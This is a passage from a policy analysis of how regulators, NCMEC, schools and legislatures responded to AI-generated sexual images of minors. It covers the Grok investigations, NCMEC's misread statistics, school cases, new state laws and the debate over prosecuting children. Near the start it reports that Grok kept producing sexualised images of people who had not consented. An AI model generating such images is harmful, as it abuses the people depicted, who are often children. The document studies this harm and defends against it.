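The US response has come mainly from police and the courts. Police have arrested several people accused of using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them, and people shown in Grok images have sued xAI. Minnesota also banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July to block the law as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026), a critic of both Musk and nudify apps, argues that xAI is right because the ban is far too broad.

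Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission and the UK's data protection regulator followed within weeks. But in February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok for creating illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act covers only services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate images that Grok posted on X, but generally not those it made in a private chat unless they were pornographic, in which case the rules concerned age checks.

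In this case, a missing category did stop an institution from acting. Ofcom could not use an image to investigate the company whose software had produced it, because that kind of service was not on the list Ofcom could regulate. A victim could ask the police to pursue the user who had requested the image. Sharing such images without consent was already a crime in the UK, and creating or requesting them became one on 6 February.

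The new restrictions did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the platform's handling of illegal content and its systems for reports and complaints. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

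## What surveys and tiplines counted

US platforms must report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline, so its records could help show how common AI-made sexual images of children have become. NCMEC has counted reports linked to generative AI since 2023. In spring 2026, its *Generative AI (GAI)* page listed 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. NCMEC also said there that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing investigators could use. For much of the previous year, reporters and senators had treated such reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

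### One box for different events

In October 2023 NCMEC added a way for companies to flag AI-generated images and videos on its reporting form. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes it as a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, ticking it means "The file contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence."

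Companies also ticked the box for other reasons. A user might have asked an AI tool for an abuse image without getting one, or uploaded an old abuse photograph to it. Or the company might have found such a photograph in data it was collecting to train a model. Companies could explain which of these they meant in an optional free-text field. NCMEC had told the Stanford interviewers about these different uses in February 2025, months before the figures caused confusion.

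NCMEC had a category for AI images by late 2023, earlier than most institutions, but it was too broad to show what had happened.

### From a half-year total to a Senate bill

The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), a reprint of that story, attributes 380,000 of the 485,000 reports to Amazon, 75,000 to OpenAI and fewer than 30 to Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Amazon was not especially known for image generation, so its share might have led someone to ask what it was reporting.

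A day later the Times corrected its story to say that the reports "comprised both A.I.-generated material and A.I. attempts to create material", according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction still didn't mention old photographs in training data. Other outlets repeated the first version, including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*.

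Within two weeks, senators were citing the number. On 22 July, John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill to encourage AI developers to look for known CSAM in their training data and report it. Cornyn's office wrote in *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that "AI-generated material has proliferated at an alarming rate" and cited nearly half a million incidents in six months. But most of those reports came from Amazon, which was doing roughly what the bill recommended. If more companies had followed Amazon's example and ticked the same box, the bill would have raised the number its sponsors cited to support it.

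NCMEC did little to prevent the misreading. In September, its *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) said that reports of generative AI "related to child sexual exploitation" rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The wording was accurate, but NCMEC gave no breakdown and added that its statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". The total also doesn't match the one in the Times. Amazon's 380,000 and OpenAI's 75,000 together exceed 440,419, so the two counts must have used different rules or different versions of the data.

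### What Amazon had reported

In a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Nearly all came from scanning training data with software that compared files to hashes of known abuse images. By that account, at least 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78 per cent, had nothing to do with AI-generated images. The number could be higher, because other companies also ticked the box for various reasons.

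Even the label "known abuse images" was wrong for most of the reports. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately made its scanner over-inclusive. Such software can look for near matches as well as exact copies, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley in April, Amazon (2026) said that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 of the 2025 reports and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 99.6 per cent as false positives. If the same rate applied in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned real abuse images, and none concerned AI-generated ones.

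A scanner can be right about almost every file and still produce mostly false alarms. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, roughly a million false alarms would mean an error on about one item in 1,800. Real abuse images were much rarer than that in the data, so false alarms outnumbered them by about 250 to one.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day the Bloomberg story appeared, arguing that its reporting form had to change. A report of an old photograph in training data looked the same as a report of a newly generated image unless the company added an explanation. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow "more granular and clearer reporting", but that reports would only be as good as the information companies chose to enter. Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives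 only the week before.

Both are right, but about different problems. A more detailed form would have let Amazon tick "found in training data", which might have prevented the misunderstanding. It would not have revealed that almost all the matches were false, because Amazon had not yet checked them. NCMEC also didn't need a new form to ask why Amazon's reports had risen from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that NCMEC had made clear to Amazon that its reports were "inactionable". It isn't public when NCMEC said so, or whether it knew by September that the reports came from training data.

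Pressure from Congress produced changes faster than the redesign did. Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon had people checking matches found on the public web before reporting them, and its reports included the source address and the file. The committee credits the inquiry, although NCMEC had already seen Amazon's reports improve in the first months of the year.

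The annual figures for 2024 may have a smaller version of the same problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, they made up 46 per cent of the 67,000. Coffren (2025), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC in December 2025, cited a 1,325 per cent increase in AI-linked reports between 2023 and 2024. Without Amazon's reports, the increase would be about 670 per cent, which is still very large. Nobody has published a breakdown of what the 2024 reports involved.

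### What the other reports contained

NCMEC first published a breakdown of the 2025 reports on 31 March 2026, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). After Amazon's retractions, NCMEC revised the total from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000". The table uses the revised figures from the later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page. Each figure is a minimum, so the percentages are approximate.

| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 | Share of 400,000 |
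|---|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ | 1.8% |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ | 7.5% |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with an AI tool, without a prompt | 145,000+ | 36% |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 3% |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000+ | 0.8% |
| An AI link, but too little information to say what kind | 200,000+ | 50% |

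Reports that clearly involved someone generating or possessing AI-made CSAM were therefore less than 2 per cent of the revised total, and about 0.5 per cent of the original 1.5 million. The true share could be much higher, because half the reports in the revised total lack details of how AI was used. If all of those involved generated images, the share would be just over half. This unexplained group grew from 133,000 to 200,000 between the two versions. The original categories, including Amazon's 1.1 million, added up to about 1.43 million rather than 1.5 million, so NCMEC may have moved the missing reports into the unexplained group.

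Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". Later figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Even excluding Amazon's reports, companies and the public filed about six times as many AI-linked reports in 2025 as everyone had filed in 2024. It is unclear how many of those involved new images, so a steep rise remains possible, but the data don't confirm a massive increase.

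Even after the correction, people have read the smaller figures too broadly. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds up the first three rows of the table and describes them as more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, by a Google vice president (Brooks, August 2026), uses the same number for reports "involving AI-generated content". But four-fifths of the 182,000 come from the third row, where the user gave an AI tool an existing abuse file and may or may not have got a new image back.

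### Images that nobody flagged

The checkbox also missed many AI-generated images. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. Unlike the totals above, which count reports, these figures count files, and one report can contain many. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation, which investigates reports of abuse imagery, found 8,029 illegal AI-generated images and videos in 491 reports in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. At that rate, about 16 files per report, 158,000 files and 7,000 reports could describe much the same activity.

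Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation look at each image, so their figures are a useful check on the American ones. They recorded 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586, or 1 per cent, were AI-generated, according to the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Reports containing realistic AI imagery rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. These figures are good evidence that the problem was growing, though from a much lower base than the American headlines implied. They are weaker evidence about schools, because pupils mostly share the pictures in private chats.

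Better detection will soon make the American numbers hard to compare with earlier ones. In its reports to NCMEC, Google now uses software to tag images that are probably AI-generated. In one 30-day period, it tagged at least one file in roughly 5,800 of 53,000 reports (about 11 per cent). At that rate, Google alone would send about 70,000 tagged reports a year. If NCMEC counts them, its 2026 total could rise steeply even if people made no more images than before. The tags are estimates, and Google says they don't settle whether an image is real.

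Voluntary disclosure by other organisations is no more dependable. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an audit of what organisations publish about child sexual exploitation, found that about half either disclosed nothing or released data with severe quality problems.

### School cases in the national data

NCMEC's published categories do not identify incidents at schools. Companies filed 21.2 million reports to its tipline in 2025, while the public filed about 170,000. Only 9 per cent of all reports concerned the United States. A fake nude that no company detects will appear in the data only if someone else, such as a principal or parent, reports it.

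In June 2026, nearly three years after NCMEC added the checkbox, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked it to define "generative AI nexus", its phrase for such reports. Ossoff (2026) also asked how many of the AI-linked reports sent to Georgia police were classified by NCMEC as school-related, and how many mentioned nudify apps. Those answers would be much better evidence about classmates making fakes than any of the totals so far.

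The Lancaster Country Day School case shows how limited the existing records are. NCMEC says more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025. Detectives in Lancaster had identified 59 victims under 18 by December 2024. Either one private school accounts for about a fifth of NCMEC's total, or the total leaves out one of the largest known school cases.

### What pupils and teachers reported

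Surveys can find incidents that nobody reported to an authority. In the summer of 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, surveyed 1,316 high school students and 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 online (*Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences*, 2024). Thorn, a nonprofit that supplies software for detecting CSAM, surveyed young people about both real and fake nudes (The Star, *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers*, 2024). In September 2024, the EdWeek Research Center surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders about deepfakes in general (Education Week, 2024).

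| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Public high school students | Knowing of a sexual deepfake of someone linked to their school, shared in the past school year | 15% |
| Thorn | Young people | Knowing peers who had made deepfake nudes | More than 10% |
| Thorn | Aged 13 to 17 | Having been sent or shown a real nude of a peer without that person's knowledge | Almost 25% |
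| EdWeek | Teachers, principals and district leaders | Believing that their students had been misled by a deepfake | 67% |

EdWeek's 67 per cent doesn't contradict the 15 per cent, because the EdWeek survey would count a student fooled by a fake video of a politician, and it relied on teachers' guesses about what students believed. Only 9 per cent of the teachers said a deepfake had misled them personally. The CDT and Thorn results are closer because both concern sexual images among young people, but they still measure different things. A student can hear about a picture without knowing who made it, and the CDT question also covered fakes of teachers.

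None of these figures is the share of students who have been victims. CDT's survey asked about "an individual associated with their school", according to Tech Policy Press' *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic*, so one image can lead hundreds of students to answer yes. If a quarter of schools had an incident and 60 per cent of their students heard about it, the survey result would be 15 per cent. The result would be the same if every school had an incident and 15 per cent of students heard about it. The survey result alone therefore can't show whether incidents happened in some schools or in all of them.

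CDT's survey does show how little the news covers. Fifteen per cent of its national sample of 1,316 is about 200 students. The news reports that Wei and colleagues reviewed covered only about ten American schools, and the sample would include very few students from those schools, so nearly all of the 200 must have been describing something that reporters never covered. Some were probably repeating rumours, but even if half were wrong, the known cases would be a small fraction of the total.

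In Thorn's figures, more than twice as many teenagers had seen a real nude shared without consent as knew a peer who had used AI to make a fake one, though the questions aren't strictly comparable. Schools therefore had plenty of experience with a very similar harm, which makes it less likely that staff were unsure how to respond only because this kind of image was new.

### Which cases become public

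An incident usually becomes public because a parent calls a reporter, police announce charges or a family sues. All three are more likely when the school has handled the incident badly. Incidents that schools handle well may never become public, since satisfied parents have little reason to talk to the press.

Suppose, using invented figures, that schools learn of 1,000 incidents and handle 700 of them well. If 2 per cent of the well-handled incidents and 20 per cent of the others reach the news, reporters will cover 14 good responses and 60 bad ones. Someone relying on the news would conclude that schools fail in 81 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

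Bad responses can also go unrecorded. If a school persuades a girl to say nothing, which is the worst response it can give, nobody outside will know. The delay in Issaquah is public because parents went to the police and a detective took notes. Incidents where the victim told only a friend are missing altogether. The documented cases therefore leave out many of the best responses and probably many of the worst, so nobody can use them to estimate how often schools fail.

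The people who complained in these cases were also unrepresentative. Westfield, Beverly Hills and Radnor are prosperous places, and Lancaster Country Day is a private school, so parents there could more easily hire lawyers, attend board meetings and get a reporter's attention. Schools in poorer districts may have had as many incidents and handled them differently.

Survey evidence suggests that the known cases may give a misleading picture of how schools punish perpetrators. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *In Deep Trouble* (2024) concluded that schools focused heavily on serious consequences for perpetrators and did not support victims. Most of the documented cases fit the finding about victims, but the brief suspension at Westfield and the expulsion of a victim at Sixth Ward don't fit the finding about perpetrators. Those two cases may have drawn attention partly because the punishments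 seemed unfair.

Selection matters less for claims that need only one example. The expulsions at Beverly Vista and the charges in Lancaster show that schools and prosecutors could act under older rules, however rarely they did. Well-documented cases can also show how a particular complaint stalled.

Publicly reported cases are weak evidence of how often a gap in the law caused schools or police to mishandle these images. In 2023, a school or police force that had no legal means of dealing with AI images was newsworthy, while a school that mishandled a leaked photograph probably was not. The public record therefore contains many fakes and few comparable real images, and it probably overrepresents cases where someone blamed a gap in the law. Comparisons between known cases, such as Radnor and Council Rock, are also limited because both became public through dissatisfied parents. Another school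 in the same suburbs might have handled the same kind of images under the same law well enough that no parent went to the press, and it would be missing from the comparison.

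## How new rules were written and whether they changed practice

Legislators, like the public, learned about these incidents from families and news reports. One Washington legislator heard sooner because his daughter attended Issaquah High School. She was not a victim, but her account led him to look into the law, according to KIRO 7's *New state deepfake image protection law goes into effect June 6*. The governor signed a law against such images less than five months after staff at the school first heard the rumour. Pennsylvania passed a law requiring teachers to report such images almost three years after the tip at Lancaster Country Day School.

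### From incident to rule

| New rule | Starting point | Governor signs | Rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's criminal offences | 18 October 2023, when staff heard the rumour | 14 March 2024, about 5 months later | 6 June 2024, about 7½ months |
| Pennsylvania's AI offence | November 2023, when the school received the tip | 2024 | 20 December 2024, about 13 months |
| Pennsylvania's duty to report | November 2023, the same tip | Late October 2026, about 35 months | Around late January 2027, about 38 months |

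Washington's bill passed the House 95 to 0, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024), and the Senate 49 to 0, according to LegiScan's *Concerning fabricated intimate or sexually explicit images and depictions* (2024). The bill extended the state's offences on sexual images of minors to fabricated images of an identifiable child, and created an offence of disclosing fabricated intimate images.

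Pennsylvania took longer, at 13 months, but for about the first half-year the tip got no further than the school and the Attorney General's office, so legislators could not respond to it. The offence took effect less than seven months after a parent first went to the police on 29 May 2024, which is slightly faster than in Washington. This comparison assumes that the Lancaster case helped to pass the 2024 law, which is not certain.

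Neither state could apply its new offences to the earlier incident, because legislatures cannot make past conduct criminal. Prosecutors in Lancaster relied on older offences.

### Why offences came before reporting duties

Both states changed their criminal law first, and Washington's 2024 law did not change the reporting duty. One likely reason is that a new offence was easier to write. Legislators already agreed that sexual images of children should be illegal, so they only had to extend a definition to cover fabricated ones.

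Pennsylvania's reporting duty raised the harder question of whether a hotline meant mainly for abuse by adults should take reports about children who harm other children. The existing law exempted most such harm. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026) lists that law's six exceptions: rape, involuntary deviate sexual intercourse, sexual assault, aggravated indecent assault, indecent assault and indecent exposure. All six concern acts done in another person's presence, not pictures. Adding pictures meant deciding that sharing an image could be as serious as some physical offences, and it would create work for every teacher, doctor and coach in the state.

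The gap in the reporting law was also harder to see than a missing offence, which police and victims discover as soon as a prosecutor declines to charge someone. Few people had reason to read the law's exceptions until District Attorney Heather Adams explained in December 2024 why nobody at the school would face charges.

That explains the first 13 months, but the legislature then took another 22. According to Pennsylvania House Democrats (2025), a state senator and a state representative announced matching bills in October 2025, after one of the Lancaster victims and her family contacted the senator. The Senate unanimously approved a different senator's version on 19 November, as Downard (2025) reported in *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials*. The House unanimously passed House Bill 2474 in May 2026, and Governor Josh Shapiro signed it that October.

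Nobody in either chamber had voted against the idea. That June, Romeo and Knoll (2026) wrote in *Pennsylvania cannot politicize child protection* that the only significant difference between the bills was whether the state needed another year to prepare. Both work for organisations that support victims of sexual violence, and they wanted the faster version. The law now takes effect 90 days after signing, instead of after the year in the original House bill. But 11 months had passed since the Senate vote, so if the argument over timing held up the bills, the delay was longer than the time saved by the faster start.

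### What Pennsylvania will require

The House bill as introduced added two offences to the list of six: sexual abuse of children, the main charge in Lancaster, and unlawful dissemination of an intimate image. It also created a separate duty for any mandated reporter with reasonable cause to suspect that child sexual abuse material exists, whether real or AI-generated and whether made by an adult or a child. The signed law keeps the main parts of both changes, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026).

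Under that wording, a counsellor who received the Lancaster tip would probably have had to call ChildLine, even without seeing a picture and regardless of the boy's age or the use of AI. The state's Department of Human Services would then have had to forward her report to the police. That should prevent a repeat of the confusion in Lancaster over who was responsible for the tip.

Legislators went further than Adams had asked and included real images as well as AI-made ones. The law also made hazing reportable, after a grand jury criticised football coaches at Cheltenham High School for failing to report it. Hazing has nothing to do with AI, so its inclusion supports the view that the larger gap concerned harm between children.

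Supporters also described other gaps. Mission Kids (2025), a child advocacy centre, told legislators that the reporting law applied only when there was a real, identifiable child. That left out pictures of invented children, but it was not a problem in Lancaster, where detectives identified dozens of real children. The sponsor's office said in Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House* that pictures in both Lancaster and a 2025 Bucks County case "went unreported to law enforcement". But the Bucks County case appears to be Council Rock, where police received a late report and charged two boys.

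The law will still leave some guesswork, although its sponsor, Representative Nikki Rivera, said there would now be "no guesswork" about whether an image was real or what the child had intended, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). A teacher at Radnor who heard only about a video of girls dancing in bikinis might still have wondered whether it counted. The wording could also cover a nude selfie that a girl sent to her boyfriend, so a pupil whose own photograph has leaked may hesitate to tell a teacher who has to report it.

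### What happened after the laws changed

Pennsylvania schools seem to have started reporting sooner even before their duty to report changed. Lancaster Country Day took more than six months from the November 2023 tip to call ChildLine. Council Rock took five days in March 2025, and Radnor says it reported its incident in December 2025 on the day administrators spoke with the families. The new criminal offence took effect between the Lancaster and Council Rock cases, but the resignations and first lawsuit at Lancaster also came in that period and could also have pushed schools to report faster. Three schools are too few to establish a trend. KYW Newsradio's *Pa. lawmakers want to expand mandatory reporting requirements to cover AI deepfakes* says that several districts had delayed because they did not know how to handle such images.

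A new offence can help detectives. In Louisiana they used one to charge two boys after the incident at Sixth Ward Middle School, but the school district still expelled one of the victims. The offence did not set out how the school should protect or discipline her. State legislators responded partly by proposing more offences. Curtis describes one bill to add digitally altered pictures to the state's law on child sexual abuse material, and another to ban using images of children to train AI to generate such material. The girl's lawyer instead wanted to make the software companies liable.

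The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 193* made it a crime to distribute a "counterfeit intimate image", and the governor signed it in March 2021, according to LegiScan's *Intimate Image Distribution Prohibition* (2021). That was more than two years before the events described in a federal lawsuit that two former pupils of Syracuse High School filed against the Davis School District on 22 October 2026. No court has ruled on their allegations.

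One of the women told The Salt Lake Tribune that she went to the school's front office in 2023, when she was a senior and boys were sharing nude pictures she had taken of herself at 14 (*In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos*, 2026). She had a photograph of the Snapchat group, the screen names and some of the boys' names. The other woman reported Instagram posts about her. The suit says the boys' accounts also put girls' faces on nude bodies (KSL, *Former Syracuse students sue school district over alleged sexual harassment*).

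The women allege that pupils made repeated reports starting in August 2023 and that the school disciplined nobody. They say administrators steered complaints into an unofficial online form, opened with a QR code, and intimidated an employee who helped victims file formal reports. They also say the principal told one of them and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives".

If this account is accurate, the missing-category explanation does not fit this case well. The complaints covered both real and fake images, and the school acted on neither. Real nude photographs of a 14-year-old had been illegal for decades, and the women's lawyer says the district had written policies on cyberbullying and sexual harassment. The first woman's evidence was also much better than the rumours available to staff at Sixth Ward or Radnor. If the principal made the remark about the boys' lives, it suggests that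 he understood the accusation and was more worried about its effect on the accused.

However, Utah's offence was a weak test of whether creating a specific crime changes what schools do. It applied to people who distribute images and gave schools no duties. It also may not have covered most of the accused boys, because a 2022 amendment replaced "individual" with "actor who is 18 years or older", according to Vote Smart's *Specifies Definition for Unlawful Distribution of Counterfeit Intimate Images*.

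### What school staff know

Unlike evidence from lawsuits, survey evidence does not depend on who sues. In September 2024, over half of the educators in a national survey had received no training on deepfakes or thought their training was poor, Education Week reported. Only 15 per cent of students said their school had explained whom to tell about a deepfake, and 19 per cent said it had explained what deepfakes are, according to Center for Democracy & Technology figures in Education Week (2024).

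Nearly every state had a law on sexual deepfakes by early 2026. Yet new survey data that November showed that many educators did not know the risks well, as Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*. Knowledge may have improved somewhat in between, and a teacher who knows little about deepfakes might still call the right person. But most schools evidently did not get the training that goes with the new laws, and a teacher who has never heard of an offence will not use it to classify a complaint.

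The most certain improvements are outside schools. Police in most states can now charge someone over a fake sexual image of an adult, which police in few states could do in 2023. The Take It Down Act also gives victims a removal deadline they can hold platforms to. Utah has added its own 48-hour removal rule, which takes effect in 2027, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

### Naming the tool or naming the harm

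Utah's 2021 offence also shows how a tool-based rule can go out of date. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) described it as covering pictures made with editing software, such as a face moved onto another body. In 2024 the law's sponsor, Senator Karen Kwan, introduced a second bill to cover pictures generated entirely by AI. The definition now covers an image that someone has "edited, manipulated, generated, or altered", according to WomensLaw's *Unlawful distribution of a counterfeit intimate image* (2025).

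The old wording might have covered most school cases, because nudify apps alter real photographs. But a defence lawyer could have disputed its meaning, as one in Halifax successfully did with the word "recording".

Naming AI in a rule still has some value, because a teacher who skims a handbook for "AI" or "deepfake" will find that rule faster than one about degrading images. Legislators and school boards can get this benefit without Utah's problem by defining the harm first and then giving AI-made pictures as an example, roughly as Reddit did in 2018.

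A few kinds of conduct do need a rule about the technology. Louisiana's proposed ban on training AI with images of children covers conduct that occurs before anyone has made a picture of a particular victim. Its sponsor said that without the ban, someone could argue, "I did not produce the image, AI did."

A broadly worded rule doesn't protect anyone if staff ignore it. Sexual harassment is clearly a harm-based category. Beverly Vista had it in its disciplinary code and expelled five boys, but Davis allegedly had it in a written policy and disciplined nobody.

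### Britain and Australia

British schools had national guidance on shared nudes well before AI made the problem worse. Under the guidance, staff should report an incident to the school's designated safeguarding lead, a senior person responsible for child protection, and should not copy the picture. A 2024 update explicitly included AI-generated images. Such advice would have been useful to an American teacher in 2023 because it covers whom to tell and what to do with evidence, the two questions that caused trouble in Issaquah.

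It is harder to tell whether the new rules led schools to handle cases better. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which 49 per cent of 500 UK headteachers said they had dealt with a pupil's image that someone had misused, manipulated or used for blackmail. Fewer than half said that their school's process for getting consent to use pupils' photographs addressed the threat of deepfakes, and school leaders asked for more government help. The survey came from Aidos, which runs a safeguarding platform and so benefits if heads are worried. It also combined several kinds of incident, and it mainly shows that heads want more support, not how well they handled cases.

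Some of those cases do not fit guidance written for pupils who share pictures, because the offender need not be a pupil. Lucas describes a case in which someone took pupils' pictures from a secondary school's website, used AI to turn them into abuse images and sent these to the school with a ransom demand. A working group on online harms has recommended that schools remove all identifiable pictures of pupils from their websites, a preventive step that no disciplinary code would include.

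Since 2018, victims in Australia have been able to ask the national online safety regulator to get intimate images removed, whether real or altered. A girl can therefore get help without persuading her school to act or the police to find a culprit. Adult victims in the United States had no comparable federal remedy until the Take It Down Act.

The criminal law came much later. The first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law, a man who had made and shared explicit images of a teenage girl, was sentenced to two years and three months in October 2026. The judge found no malicious motive and released him at once on a three-year good-behaviour order, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). One sentence is little evidence of how well the removal scheme works, which depends on how quickly images come down and how often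 they reappear. On this evidence, Britain and Australia had better-designed rules earlier, but it is too soon to conclude that their schools handled complaints better.

### Whether to charge children

Most of the accused in school cases are children, and many of the offences carry penalties meant for adults who abuse children. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the complaint against Lancaster Country Day, both boys pleaded guilty to "59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children and criminal conspiracy".

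People who favour prosecution point first to the harm. One Lancaster County survivor quoted by Romeo and Knoll called for accountability and for laws that treat such images as "real abuse with real victims". Police can also use powers that principals lack, such as the subpoena that reportedly led them to a second boy in Council Rock. A court can forbid contact with the victims and order restitution. If the allegations in Utah are true, leaving discipline to the school can mean that nothing happens.

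Pfefferkorn makes the main opposing case, arguing that criminal law does not suit every child who makes such a picture and that states should put behavioural interventions ahead of punishment. These interventions might include counselling, work with the child on what they did to their victims, and school measures to keep the child and victims apart. She says they should reflect what is known about child development and trauma, and should treat pupils fairly, since schools and police do not discipline all groups of children equally. She also found that states had mostly criminalised the images without deciding what to do with child offenders.

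Prosecution can be hard on victims too. Romeo and Knoll, who support stronger reporting laws, describe children telling the same story to school officials, detectives and advocates, with "each retelling reopening the wound". Heavy charges might also discourage classmates from admitting they have a copy, which would make it harder to find out who made the picture.

The word "felony" makes the two sides seem further apart than they are in practice. The boys in Lancaster and in Almendralejo, Spain, all got probation. Juvenile courts can order treatment and supervision, and Pfefferkorn does not rule out sending serious cases to them.

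Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should decide how to handle a case. Under Pennsylvania's new law, a school will have to report to the police, but prosecutors can still choose counselling for a boy who made one picture and deleted it. That seems better than leaving the choice to a principal, who may know the boy's family and has the school's reputation to consider. But it works only if prosecutors use their discretion, and a boy might reasonably doubt that they will after two 14-year-olds each faced 59 counts. States that spare children from prosecution, as Utah seems to have done with its counterfeit-image offence, depend even more on schools to respond properly.

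A sensible starting point would be to charge only boys who target many girls, make threats, demand money or continue after a warning. But the argument for this so far rests on principles and a handful of cases, and data on which boys reoffend could change the conclusion.

### What a prepared school does

Schools can adopt their own policies without waiting for legislators. The Center for Democracy & Technology has written a model policy for school districts that covers both real and fake images, according to EdCal's *Survey* (2025). Pfefferkorn recommends that states clarify when staff must report and consider defining the conduct as cyberbullying. Schools can also use the documented failures to help decide what their own written plans should contain.

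| Part of the plan | What staff do | A case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A named contact | One trained person, with a deputy, receives every complaint, and pupils know who it is | At Davis, pupils allegedly had to use an unofficial online form |
| An outside report | Whoever hears the complaint calls the hotline or police that day, before the school finishes its own inquiry | Issaquah took six days and Lancaster more than six months |
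| Evidence | Nobody copies or forwards the picture. Staff write down who saw it, when, and on which account or device, and ask police how to preserve phones | Parents at Radnor did not know whether to save a phone or delete everything |
| Safety before proof | Staff separate the pupils, supervise the bus or let a parent collect the victim | Sixth Ward put a girl and the boy she suspected on the same bus |
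| Victim support | One person interviews her, with a parent if she wants, and someone helps her request removal and find counselling | A girl at Radnor came out of an interview thinking that staff did not believe her |
| Protection for those who report | The school does not punish a pupil for showing an adult the picture, or an employee for reporting it | Davis allegedly intimidated an employee who helped victims |

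Some of these parts conflict with existing rules. Louisiana's bullying statute, for instance, requires schools to obtain copies of visual evidence. A district lawyer should settle that conflict before an incident, because a principal will not have time to do it during one. The plan also needs a backup for the named contact in case that person is a victim, a relative of the accused or the subject of the complaint.

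Protection for people who report also needs limits. It should cover a boy who shows a teacher a picture somebody sent him, but not one who forwards it to ten friends and says he was warning them. It would not excuse the attack on the Sixth Ward bus, though a fair school would consider the victim's attempts to get help when deciding on a punishment.

The harder problem is getting people to follow the plan. Under Issaquah's written procedure, staff were already not supposed to wait for proof, but the assistant principal still waited. Pennsylvania's 2026 school code will bring in cyberbullying policies and lessons on social media (Scolnick, 2026, *Pa.'s public school code puts a priority on student safety, mental health*), but another policy could go unused like the old ones. Staff would be more likely to use it if they had rehearsed a case, and if the named contact had to log the time of each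 complaint and outside call for someone at the district to check. Victim support also needs people to provide it. Romeo and Knoll report that federal funding cuts have forced sexual assault centres to scale back prevention work, and a school that promises counselling may find that the nearest centre has a long waiting list.

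## What the record predicts for other unfamiliar AI harms

If the image cases show how institutions generally treat unfamiliar harms, the same patterns should appear when a company finds violent fantasies in a user's chats, or when a state office hears that an AI system has broken into another firm's computers, even though a school's plan for fake nudes would be no use in either case. Five patterns are specific enough that such events could disprove them.

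| Prediction | An image case behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first body to hear of the harm thinks it is someone else's job | In Lancaster, the school and the Attorney General's office may each have left the tip to the other | The first body accepts the job and deals with it |
| Staff apply the nearest rule they know, sometimes against the victim | Lafourche Parish expelled a girl for fighting | Staff treat the harm as new, or find a rule that suits it |
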